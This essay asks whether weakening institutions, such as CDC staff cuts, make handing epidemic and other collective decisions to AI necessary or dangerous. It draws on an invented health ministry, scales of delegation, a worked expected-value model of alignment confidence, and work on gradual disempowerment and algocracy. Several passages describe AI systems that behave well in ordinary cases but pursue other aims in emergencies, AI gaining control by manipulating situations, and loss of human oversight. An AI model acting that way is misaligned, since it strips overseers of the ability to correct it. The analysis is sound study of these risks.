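# Whether weakening human institutions and cognition make it necessary, or dangerous, to let AI solve global problems

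## The question and the terms it needs

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting an AI system make decisions that people would otherwise make. Much delegation is minor, as when a mail program files a message as spam. The dispute is about collective decisions, such as how a country responds to an epidemic. Some people make the necessity argument, which holds that individuals and institutions are becoming less able to solve global problems and fall so far short that AI must increasingly decide for them. Others answer that people could lose control of their future this way, and that weak institutions make such a loss more likely and harder to reverse. Both sides are arguing about a *handover*, which means delegation of collective decisions so broad that people no longer effectively steer the outcome.

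Budget cuts and resignations have left an imaginary health ministry without most of its epidemiologists, the specialists who track how diseases spread and advise on how to stop them. A new respiratory virus has reached a neighbouring country. A company offers the ministry an AI system that would run the whole response, and the minister has a month to reply. The system would read the case reports, forecast the spread, and set school closures, travel limits and vaccine allocation for each region each week.

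The ministry is invented, but its staffing problem has a real counterpart. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that responds to outbreaks, had 12,934 employees in January 2025 and 9,453 in March 2026, according to government personnel data in *Changes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (Johnson, Harduar Morano and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also surveyed 624 current and former CDC workers. Of those who answered the question, 99% said that changes under the current administration had reduced the agency's capacity to respond to a pandemic or other health emergency. That percentage may be inflated, because the researchers recruited mainly by word of mouth and reached perhaps 5% of the workforce, and people angry about the cuts had more reason to reply. The headcount does not depend on the survey. In its *AI Strategy* for fiscal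 years 2026 to 2030, CDC aims to speed up detection and response and lighten the burden on staff, which is much less than the company is offering the minister.

### Three questions in one offer

The handover is needed only if no alternative would be good enough in time. The ministry might rehire staff or borrow epidemiologists from a neighbour. It might also take the system's forecasts but keep the decisions, which would be *assistive use*, where AI informs, forecasts, translates or mediates while people make the decision. So the handover isn't shown to be needed just because the system would do better than the depleted ministry does now.

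How much AI seems to help depends a lot on what it is compared with. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in a group of US states between April and December 2020. They gave each state an agent built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and let the agents coordinate the timing of travel between states. They present these agents as assistants to policymakers. Simulated infections were 39.0% below the real total and deaths 27.0% below. The agents also did better than simple travel rules of the sort an expert might devise. But the researchers did not test human officials who had the same simulator, which is the comparison the minister would want.

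How dangerous the handover is depends on how likely the system is to choose badly and on whether anyone would notice and be able to correct the mistake. Either can change without the other. Suppose the system handles three outbreaks well and the ministry, reassured, closes what remains of its epidemiology department. The system is no worse than before, but a mistake in the fourth outbreak would do more damage because the ministry would be less able to catch and correct it.

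Whether the ministry's weakness made the handover more likely is a question about causes, and answering it requires knowing whether a fully staffed ministry would have turned down the same offer. Timing alone is not enough to answer it. For example, *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, lost more than 4,000 staff in just over a year while its count of AI uses rose from 82 to 124. The cuts may not have caused the rise, because AI tools also improved over that period and a fully staffed NIH might have adopted just as many. Many of the projects were also still pilots, and using AI in a project is much less than handing it decisions.

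Answering one question does not settle the others. The ministry might need the system and still run a grave risk by accepting it. Or it might not need the system, because a neighbour would have lent it staff, but accept it anyway because nobody was left at the ministry to ask for that help.

### Five degrees of delegation

For the minister's purposes, an AI system "decides" when its output takes effect without a person choosing it. Engineers have graded how people and machines divide work for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes several of their scales, starting with a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. The last is a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which sorts AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These scales mostly measure how much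 of the work the user still does. A scale based on who can stop or undo a decision is more useful to a ministry, and five degrees are enough to cover the possibilities.

At the lowest degree, *AI informs*. The ministry's system collects signals and staff decide what they mean. Massachusetts already works this way in part. Scientific American's *Trump’s Health Cuts Leave States with Gaping Holes in Disease Surveillance* describes how the state's health director relies on an AI platform called BEACON to help replace data that used to come from the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO). BEACON scans news reports for signs of outbreaks, and human experts then assess which signals pose a real risk. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs the centre that houses BEACON, cautions that it cannot replicate the WHO's monitoring across 194 countries. Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance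 smarter, faster, and more useful* (2025) suggests that AI agents could also collect data by sending patients online surveys, interviewing them by chatbot and, where state law allows, filling gaps from hospital records. Much current use is more routine. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* covers a survey of 105 field epidemiologists, in which 66% used AI in their work and 91% of those users had it troubleshoot their code.

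When *AI recommends*, the system proposes a policy and nothing happens until an official approves it. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type, tested on past COVID-19 and influenza data. An LLM drafts an intervention, choosing only from actions that satisfy fixed public-health rules. A second model, trained on the course of past epidemics, predicts how each region's epidemic would develop under that intervention. The system then uses the prediction to revise the draft and stores a "lesson" for later rounds. Averaged over six LLMs, cumulative hospitalisations fell by about 16%. This is an estimate that depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, because historical records don't contain the outcomes of policies that nobody tried. Memon and colleagues intend the recommendations to remain subject to expert approval, so the ministry needs to have experts.

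When *AI decides unless a person objects*, the AI's decision takes effect by default. Suppose the system issues next week's restrictions on Friday, and they take effect on Monday unless an official blocks them. The forecasts and software may be exactly the same as before, but officials now approve the restrictions by doing nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but milder arrangement, in which the agent asks for approval only when it fails or reaches a high-risk step. The paper lists preventing "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an open problem. With two officials left and sixty regional orders to read every Friday, the ministry would soon face this problem.

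In another arrangement, *AI decides and people can overrule it later*. The orders take effect at once, and a review panel can cancel them afterwards. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) includes a comparable level, at which users can correct, override and compensate for automatic decisions after they are made. Compensation is difficult in an epidemic because the panel can reopen a school but cannot give back the lost term, and it cannot undo infections if the system relaxed restrictions too early.

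*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) gives a small-scale example of letting AI decide. The researchers prompted an LLM to act as the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week the agent received recent case counts and a sample of its own past decisions, forecast the next week's cases and set a level of business restrictions, which the simulation applied automatically. With only this information, the agent tightened restrictions as cases rose and relaxed them as cases fell. When the researchers added a paragraph explaining how infection, immunity and restrictions affect one another, cumulative cases over the year dropped by about a third in the simpler of their two simulated worlds. Averaging ten copies of the agent roughly halved cases when the prompt included that paragraph, but worsened the outcome when it didn't. So whoever writes the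 instructions still has considerable influence, even when the agent makes every weekly decision. No one in the simulation could object to the agent's decisions or overrule them, and the researchers say that testing such agents in the real world is not yet feasible.

At the far end, *AI decides and nobody can in practice overrule it*. The law may still give the minister every power, but hospitals now plan their staffing around the system's output, the ministry has let its own data feeds lapse, and none of its staff could draw up an alternative plan. Feng and colleagues give the user an emergency off switch even in their scale's observer role, where the agent makes all the decisions, but they don't say what happens after someone presses it. If the ministry switched its system off, the virus would keep spreading and the ministry would have no plan.

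The degree of delegation on paper can differ from the degree in practice. A ministry that approves every recommendation because nobody there can judge them has delegated far more than its rules suggest. This can result from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately, or from *deskilling*, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. Whether a delegation amounts to a handover also depends on its breadth. It is a handover if nobody can overrule the system on the epidemic response as a whole, but only a small, badly designed delegation if nobody can overrule it on the allocation of one batch of vaccine.

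### Capacity, alignment and reversibility

*Human capacity* is the ability of people and their organisations to understand, decide and correct errors. *Cognitive capacity* belongs to people, and includes an official's ability to read a forecast, weigh it against other evidence and spot a bad assumption. *Institutional capacity* belongs to organisations, and includes staff, money, data, legal powers and working relations with other bodies. Either can fall without the other. The CDC's loss of posts reduced its institutional capacity, but does not show that the epidemiologists who stayed reason any worse. A fully staffed ministry could still lose cognitive capacity if its staff stopped practising the work. The ability to correct errors is the easiest part of capacity for outsiders to overlook. One CDC scientist told Johnson and colleagues that the harm from the cuts would be hard to quantify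 because the cuts had also damaged the agency's ability to collect the data.

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims that the people it serves intend. It differs from competence, because a system with the right aims will still fail if its model of the virus is poor, and a very capable system can succeed at the wrong thing. In the framework that Memon and colleagues use, someone has to specify whether the goal is to minimise total hospitalisations, lower the peak burden on hospitals, stay within a budget or meet a fairness constraint. These goals conflict. If the ministry's system minimises hospitalisations by keeping schools shut for a year, and the public wanted schools open even if more people fell ill, the system is poorly aligned with the public, though it may be perfectly aligned with the minister. Judging alignment therefore requires specifying whom the system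 serves, which is hard in a divided country.

*Reversibility* is whether people can still take back a delegated decision, in law and in practice. The legal position is usually easy to check, since the minister can read the contract and the statute. Taking the decision back in practice depends on whether anyone can still do the work, and that ability can decay while the contract stays the same. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction on a much larger scale, where formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. They reserve the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of restoring it. Temporary delegation and heavy dependence do not meet that standard on their own.

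The term *gradual disempowerment* comes from a 2025 paper of the same name by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. It means the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. The ministry's contract would be one such step.

### Two ways for a gap to grow

The necessity argument rests on a gap between what problems demand and what people can do about them. Write $D(t)$ for the demands of the problems at time $t$ and $H(t)$ for human capacity. The gap is then

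$$G(t) = D(t) - H(t).$$

The gap grows whenever $D$ rises faster than $H$. Capacity can fall while the problems stay the same, as when the ministry loses its epidemiologists in a quiet year. The problems can also get harder while capacity holds steady or even improves, as when a fully staffed ministry faces a virus that spreads faster than any before it. Sienicki and Sienicki use the same kind of subtraction to compare the capabilities of AI systems with the capacity to control them, and their warnings also apply here. Neither quantity has an agreed unit. A gap can widen without causing failure if there was capacity to spare, and a constant gap may already be too wide.

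In 2026, the CDC faced both changes at once. Federal News Network's *CDC’s Ebola fight contends with staffing cuts and low employee morale* (2026) describes how the agency had to respond to an Ebola outbreak after losing about 27% of its staff since fiscal 2024. According to the CDC's own analyses, the outbreak could become the worst on record.

The cause of a gap affects what could close it. Much of the CDC's loss came from layoffs and incentives to leave, and a government that cut posts can fill them again, though perhaps slowly. More than a year after the cuts, the agency was behind other health agencies in hiring, according to the union in ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026). If the problems have become harder, returning to the old headcount would close only part of the gap. "Our institutions can no longer cope" could mean either that capacity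 has fallen or that the problems have become harder. Evidence that people's skills have declined supports only the first explanation.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Evidence on whether AI is needed comes from measurements of human capacity over time and from tests that compare AI deciding alone with people deciding with AI's help. Evidence on whether it is dangerous comes from the records of governments that gave decisions to machines, especially how long errors lasted and whether anyone managed to reverse them, and from experiments on whether relying on AI weakens judgment. The most direct evidence on whether weakness makes a handover more likely would compare how strong and weak institutions respond to the same offer to let AI decide. Surveys of who wants AI to decide help a little, since they can show whether people who distrust institutions are more willing to delegate.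 Theoretical models can show how weakness might speed a handover, but finding out whether it has requires observation.

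## The argument that weakening human capacity makes AI decisions necessary

Set out in steps, the necessity argument has five premises:

1. Global problems have outgrown human capacity, or soon will.
2. Failure to solve them would be grave.
3. AI can decide better than people can.
4. The AI will pursue the aims that people intend.
5. Nothing short of a handover will close the gap in time.

If all five claims are true, people must either hand the decisions over or accept a grave failure, but if any one is false, they may have another option. Even if the imaginary health ministry had no epidemiologists and a deadly virus were at the border, the minister could be right to turn the company down, because the system might forecast badly, serve the company's interests, or do just as much good as an adviser. Evidence that human abilities are declining bears directly on only the first claim.

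Three writers make the best cases for parts of this argument, but none defends all of it. Kyrtin Atreides (2023), in *The Human Governance Problem*, claims that society has become too complex for human minds and that only AI can cope, but he wants the AI to advise governments. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*, described a growing shortfall of solutions but did not propose AI as the remedy. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, defends handing control to AI if it is aligned, but his reasons would hold even if people were as capable as ever.

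### Problems that outgrow the people who manage them

Homer-Dixon asked whether poor countries could adapt as water, cropland, forests and fish became scarcer. He used "ingenuity" to mean ideas that people apply to practical problems, whether or not they are new. A society's requirement for ingenuity is the minimum it needs to keep its people as satisfied as they are now, despite the scarcity. Its supply is the amount it actually delivers, which includes both thinking of solutions and putting them into practice. An ingenuity gap opens when supply falls short of the requirement, so it has the same form as the gap $G(t)$ between demands and capacity.

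Scarcity raises the requirement because resources depend on one another. A country that loses its forests loses wood and also soil, because rain runs off faster and washes it away. The silt clogs reservoirs and can smother the coral reefs that sustain local fisheries. Officials then face several connected shortages at once. Homer-Dixon draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied breakdowns in complex systems and argued that shocks spread quickly and unpredictably where there are many hidden connections and little slack.

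Scarcity can also reduce the supply of ingenuity. When a resource runs short, groups act to protect their share of it. Small groups with narrow interests organise faster than large ones, so they can often block the law or institution that would have eased the shortage, which Homer-Dixon calls "social friction". This is probably the most worrying part of his account, because scarcity makes the problem harder and also weakens the institutions that have to solve it.

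It is much less clear how large the gap is or whether it is growing. Homer-Dixon says he has no precise measures and calls his argument heuristic. He concedes that every generation thinks the world is becoming too complex and that people often manage well in the end. Scarcity can even increase the supply of ingenuity, since higher prices reward whoever finds a substitute. In a book also called *The Ingenuity Gap*, Homer-Dixon (2000) widened the argument to the complexity and pace of world events in general, but a Times Higher Education review, *Giving us an earthly chance*, found that a tight definition of ingenuity "proves elusive".

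He also doesn't claim that people have become less able. In Penguin Random House's *Author Q&A* about the book, he says that today's leaders are probably as smart and well motivated as earlier ones, but look inadequate because their problems are so much more complex. He adds that interest groups have become better at blocking bold policies. These claims concern rising demands and obstructed institutions, so they don't support the view that human cognition is declining.

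Atreides, by contrast, starts with the limits of the individual mind. People have limited "cognitive bandwidth", roughly the amount of information they can take in and reason about. When a problem exceeds it, they simplify and fall back on mental shortcuts, which produce systematic errors. He points out that the US tariff schedule ran to 4,334 pages in 2022 and that bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000 pages. In his view, even a moderately sized city is too complex for people to run well with current methods. The usual remedies make matters worse, because each new law adds a layer of bureaucracy with its own loopholes. Hiring consultants only moves the problem to other people with the same limits.

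Page counts are weak evidence for this. A customs officer needs only the lines of the tariff schedule that cover the goods in front of her, and organisations exist partly so that nobody has to understand everything. Atreides answers that specialists lose a great deal when they communicate with one another, and that problems grow in the gaps between their fields. That is plausible, but he gives examples and does not measure how much they lose or whether the loss is growing. He also writes that groups of people can achieve a kind of "superintelligence" by working together in ways that reduce bias. If he is right, we can't infer what an institution can do from the limits of one person's mind.

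The premise that failure would be grave is easier to accept, but "grave" covers very different outcomes. A botched response to an epidemic could kill many thousands of people and still leave a country able to learn from its mistakes, whereas Atreides has human extinction in mind. The size of the gap does not show which outcome is at stake because, as Homer-Dixon notes, a shortage that does little harm may still take a lot of ingenuity to fix.

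### Whether AI would decide better

Davidson makes the most direct case for letting AI decide, in notes he calls "very rough". Responding to Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, he objects to treating the transfer of decisions to AI as bad in itself. He writes that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could be much better on every count, so it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". He compares leaving big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. He would be content for humans to make almost none of the decisions, as long as the decisions were good for them or were what they would have wanted.

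Davidson's argument differs from Homer-Dixon's because it concerns a gap between people and AI, which could open if AI improved while people stayed the same. Such a gap gives people a reason to prefer AI decisions, but does not by itself make them necessary. A ministry that handles epidemics adequately could carry on as it is, even if AI would handle them better.

The fact that people are failing at a problem doesn't show that AI would succeed. Some problems are hard for anyone. If nobody has data on how a new virus spreads, an AI that reasons faster still has to guess. A weak institution can also make the AI worse. A health ministry's AI system, for example, would rely on case reports that the ministry no longer has the staff to collect properly. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Human Stupidity*, Nouriel Roubini starts from the same premise as Atreides, that politics is too dysfunctional to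 manage even obvious threats, and treats this as a reason for caution about what AI will achieve. The same dysfunctional governments would have to buy the system, supply its data and carry out its decisions.

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher accepts that algorithms already predict better than human experts in certain fields. But a prediction is only part of a decision, and showing that AI decides better than people requires tests that give both the same task.

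Atreides's claim also covers fewer systems than it first appears to. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means a system that performs a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the average human and has consciousness, emotional experience and free will. He excludes the language models behind chatbots, which produce text by predicting the next word, and regards their spread as part of the problem. His lab was preparing systems of the kind he recommends, so he had a professional interest in the conclusion. Even if his account of human limits is correct, the minister cannot use it to decide whether to trust a product built on a language model.

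### Whether it would pursue the right aims

Davidson's argument depends on alignment throughout. He opposes keeping AI from replacing people "even once we have strong evidence of deep alignment", which leaves open who would collect and judge that evidence.

At the ministry, the staff who remained after the epidemiologists left would have to check the system's aims, which would take largely the skills that the ministry has lost. Stronger evidence that officials can't manage an epidemic is therefore also a stronger reason to doubt their judgment when they approve a system to manage one.

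A defender could reply that checking is often easier than doing. The minister can see whether hospitalisations fell without being able to draw up a plan. Such checking works when results come quickly and are easy to read, but it works badly for a system that behaves well in ordinary outbreaks and pursues something else in a rare emergency, because the minister would learn of the difference only during the emergency. Outside inspectors could help, if the ministry had access to them and knew enough to choose good ones.

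It also matters whose aims the system would serve. In the comments on Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects officials to end up rubber-stamping the output of a government's AI systems if those systems are aligned with the state as an institution, leaving no human with real power. If the systems are aligned with a particular person, such as the president, he expects the country to move towards personal dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see this coming and adjust the systems' goals, and why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. His reply assumes that officials would notice the problem and be able to act on it, but the necessity argument starts from doubts about whether they could.

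Atreides thinks recommendation algorithms and advertising have already made large parts of the public more polarised, addicted and predictable, so he wants AGI aligned with "mentally healthy humans" rather than with popular opinion. Someone would have to decide who counts as mentally healthy, and if human judgment is as damaged as he believes, it's hard to see who could make that decision reliably.

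### Disagreements that more intelligence would not settle

Some of what looks like incompetence is disagreement. Atreides cites the Colorado River as an absurd failure of government. Under a 1922 compact, states in the US South-West have allocated 15 million acre-feet of its water a year, significantly more than the river carries on average. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Recognising this shortfall does not require superhuman bandwidth. The harder problem is that somebody has to accept less water, and farmers, cities and states disagree about who. An AI could show the consequences of each division and perhaps find a deal that people had missed, but better reasoning would not let it discover who rightfully owns the water.

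The ministry's decision about schools is the same kind of choice. The minister could learn from a perfect forecast how many hospitalisations another month of closure would prevent, but not how many would justify a lost month of teaching. People can disagree about that without being mistaken.

In an interview with Penguin Random House, Homer-Dixon says that the problem of the ingenuity gap "resides at the level of values", because how much ingenuity is needed depends on what people want. If everyone insists on large houses, big cars and Caribbean holidays, the world will need far more ingenuity than if people are content with less. So a society can narrow the gap by changing its aims. An AI could also narrow it by changing those aims on people's behalf, but then it would not be solving the problem they had set it.

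Both advocates of AI have proposals for handling disagreement. Atreides imagines an advisory system of several AI "cores", each holding the values of one political party's supporters and weighted by the latest vote. Davidson suggests that many problems of oversight could be fixed if everyone had an AI that represented their political interests. Either scheme might produce better bargains than a legislature does. But under both, people still supply the aims, and even if AI pursues those aims more competently, someone has to choose the rule for combining them, including how far a majority may go against a minority.

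### Whether anything less would do

Atreides considers and rejects several alternatives to AGI. He thinks simplifying government works only while people can still understand the whole system, and he believes they no longer can. He also dismisses brains grown in a dish and "hive minds" made by linking people's brains to computers as further off and less compatible with human society. He proposes that AGI provide policy advice "without directly making any governing decisions", which would be *assistive use*. If that would be enough to prevent extinction, as he seems to believe, his paper counts against the claim that a handover is necessary.

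He might still be too optimistic about advice. Officials who cannot judge the system's recommendations may approve them all, which would in practice hand the decisions to the system. This is an objection to his proposal, but a defender of the necessity argument would still have to show that trained officials with good tools could not do better.

Homer-Dixon points to older and slower remedies, such as secure property rights, competent civil services, public research, and prices that reflect the damage done by using a resource. He also stresses that societies need "social ingenuity", meaning ideas about laws and institutions, before they can produce much technical ingenuity. Three decades after the article, in the Canada School of Public Service's *Reflections by Thomas Homer-Dixon* (2026), he urged humility, experimentation and long-term thinking in response to a "polycrisis" of interacting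 threats.

The best reply is that there may be no time to rebuild human expertise. Training an epidemiologist takes years, and the minister has a month. That is a serious argument for using the system in this outbreak, but a much weaker one for letting it run every outbreak after that, since the ministry could spend the years between outbreaks rebuilding. A short deadline supports emergency delegation with an end date, and supports permanent handover only if the emergencies never stop or rebuilding is impossible.

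### Whether deciding better gives a right to decide

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion that people should hand over their decisions assumes that being better at making decisions is enough to justify making them. The philosopher David Estlund attacks a similar assumption about human experts. In Danaher's account of the reasoning Estlund opposes, some political outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at identifying which. A government that reaches better outcomes is more legitimate, meaning that it has more right to impose its decisions. So, on this view, a society should concentrate authority in the people who know best, an arrangement called *epistocracy*.

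Estlund objects to the step from knowledge to authority. A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that gives her no right to decide for him. Estlund argues that rulers must be able to justify their rule with reasons that the people they rule can understand and could not reasonably reject. People can reasonably be suspicious of a group that claims to know best, even when the group is right, because they can't tell whether it does or whose interests it will serve. The objection applies to AI with little change. An AI system's excellent record gives a government a reason to consult it, but citizens could accept that record and still deny that it settles who should rule them.

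Jason Brennan gives the best-known reply in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that governments presumptively wrong people when they take away their life, liberty or property, or seriously harm their prospects, through incompetent decisions or in bad faith. He thinks citizens can complain about an incompetent government just as a defendant can fairly complain about a jury that ignored the evidence, even if it happened to reach the right verdict. A defender of expertise then has to show only that incompetent decision-makers have no right to rule and that a more competent method is available, not that experts have a right to rule.

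That is a good answer to anyone who treats existing institutions as legitimate whatever they do, but it gives less support to handing decisions to AI. Brennan is concerned with more and less competent people, but his principle would apply equally to AI. A government that imposed the decisions of an untested or misaligned system would also violate it. People would therefore need good evidence that AI decides better and pursues the right aims before they could invoke Brennan in favour of a handover.

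Danaher applies Estlund's concern to algorithms. He uses *algocracy* to mean a system of government in which computer algorithms structure and constrain how people take part, which can happen without any machine seizing power. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both.

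He illustrates it with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that public decisions could go the same way. Besides knowing that a tax algorithm picks out likely evaders, citizens would need to be able to examine and challenge the factors behind its choices, though not every line of code. He thinks this will be difficult because companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, machine-learning systems often can't provide reasons for their outputs, and new algorithms run on top of many older ones.

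*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opaque government is illegitimate because it leads to rulers breaching their obligations to the public or violating its rights. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the same way human rulers are, so opacity may not make algocracy, or rule by algorithm, illegitimate for the same reason. The paper concludes that critics of algocracy need a new basis for their objection. One possible basis is the conduct of the people who hand power to algorithms. An algorithm may owe citizens no explanation, but a minister who gives it power still owes them one.

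Danaher does not think the legitimacy problem rules out algorithms. He judges a decision procedure by both its results and how it treats people, and he takes the possible benefits of algorithms seriously, including better tax collection and perhaps less biased policing. He weighs the loss of participation against those benefits. On this view, if the alternative really were extinction, as Atreides claims, it would be hard to argue that participation should come first.

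### How confident in alignment people would need to be

A calculation can show how much depends on each premise. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration. Score success as 1, ordinary failure as 0 and an irrecoverable loss as $-L$. People succeed with probability $h$ and otherwise fail in the ordinary way, and an aligned AI does the same with probability $a$. A misaligned AI always causes the irrecoverable loss. If the probability that the AI is aligned is $p$, the expected value of a handover is $pa - (1-p)L$, and the expected value of leaving the decision with people is $h$. The handover comes out ahead only when

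$$pa - (1-p)L > h, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{h+L}{a+L}.$$

This example assumes that an aligned AI succeeds 90% of the time ($a = 0.9$). In the last row, leaving the decision with people carries its own 20% risk of the irrecoverable loss, which lowers the value of that choice to $0.3 - 0.2L$.

| Loss $L$ | People succeed ($h$) | People cause the irrecoverable loss | Minimum probability of alignment |
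|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 56% |
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% | 96.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 0% | 94.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 20% | 76% |

If a misaligned AI could do no worse than fail in the ordinary way ($L = 0$), a fall in people's success rate from 50% to 30% would lower the threshold from 56% to 33%. But if misalignment would cause a loss ten times as large as the benefit of success, the same fall would lower the threshold by less than two percentage points, and people would still need to be almost certain that the AI was aligned.

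A risk that people will cause the irrecoverable loss themselves lowers the threshold much more than a drop in their ordinary success rate does. With $L = 10$, each percentage point of that risk lowers it ten times as much. As $L$ becomes very large, ordinary success hardly matters, and handing over is better only if the AI is less likely than people are to cause the irrecoverable loss. This also explains why Atreides reaches such a strong conclusion. If people are certain to drive themselves extinct, the threshold is zero, and any chance that the AI is aligned is worth taking. His case therefore depends on how likely extinction is without AGI, and examples of bad government provide little evidence about that.

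The table also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the 20% risk is spread evenly over a century. Spending ten years testing the system would then expose people to a risk of only about 2%, and they might learn a lot about its alignment. If the same risk were concentrated in the next year, waiting would make much less sense.

Reversibility changes the result in a similar way, by making the irrecoverable loss less likely. Suppose people can notice that a system is misaligned and take a decision back in time, so that they suffer only an ordinary failure. If a fully staffed ministry would manage this nine times out of ten, the expected loss from misalignment falls from 10 to 1. If the ministry would succeed on its own 50% of the time, it needs to be 79% confident that the system is aligned before handing over the decision. If it loses its specialists, so that it would succeed on its own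 only 30% of the time and catch a misaligned system only half the time, it needs to be 90% confident. The decline increases the ministry's need for help, but it also increases how confident the ministry must be in the system's alignment before accepting that help.

The depleted ministry would also find it harder to reach that confidence. In the case where a handover is irreversible, both ministries might begin 80% confident that the system is aligned and then test it. An aligned system always passes, while a misaligned one passes 10% of the time at the fully staffed ministry and 60% of the time at the depleted one. After a pass, the fully staffed ministry should be 97.6% confident, which is above its threshold of 96.3%. The depleted ministry should be only 87% confident and needs 94.5%, so it should refuse. It could ask a neighbour for inspectors, but a neighbour willing to lend inspectors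 might also lend epidemiologists, which would reduce the need for the AI system.

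## The argument that handing over collective decisions is dangerous

People who want AI to decide and people who fear it often share the premise that AI will become much better than humans at making decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* argues briefly that people will then give AI most decisions, and that AI will also be able to take over decisions nobody gave it by manipulating situations. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) People will therefore lose control of the future, according to the argument, and a future they don't control will be bad by human standards.

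The argument also holds if AI is only cheaper or faster than people, which makes its early steps easier to believe. A ministry may well replace an epidemiologist with a system that is no better at the job but costs a tenth as much.

The later steps are harder to defend. AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already use software that far outperforms them, and they don't generally lose power as a result. A navigation app chooses every turn, but the driver chose the destination and can ignore the app. Counting the decisions machines make is therefore a poor way to measure control. Anyone making the argument has to explain how people would lose the ability to set goals, and why the machines would then choose bad ones.

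Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whom AI Impacts quotes as a probable supporter, offers part of an explanation. She compares people who train systems smarter than themselves to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult he can trust. Like the ten-year-old to whom Davidson compared human decision-makers, this child needs help. But he is as bad at choosing a manager as at running the company, because a thief could interview as well as an honest candidate.

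### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. They apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI, so an economy or a government is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. They make six claims:

1. People influence economies, governments and other large systems, which in turn shape the future. These systems satisfy human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
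2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
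5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If the drift goes far enough, especially in several systems at once, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever had to do without it. A government that wants to hide a death toll needs doctors and clerks to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or leak the figures. Because the government can't do the work without them, they have a veto that no law gives them.

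The economy depends on people in a similar way. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A coffee shop caters to its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because an employer needs their work. Earlier machines didn't change this. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person still has to know what to calculate. If AI could do both, employers would need far fewer workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people without wages want. A firm that insisted on human review of its decisions would also lose business to firms that didn't.

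Expecting AI to solve global problems could do damage before AI is able to solve them. A student who thinks machines will soon manage epidemics has less reason to spend years learning how, and a health ministry has less reason to train her. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It makes a later handover more likely and more necessary, because the people who could have done the work never learned how.

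They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may get richer from investments or state payments while their share of economic influence shrinks. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the damage it could do. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology whatever happened to its human followers. A small example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies'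 models. Sydney spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

### What a government needs from its citizens

A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them and, as the sociologist Charles Tilly argued, to give them a say. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. They contrast these with *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue. A rentier state can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army while asking little of its citizens and owing them little. If most tax came from AI profits, many more governments would be in that position.

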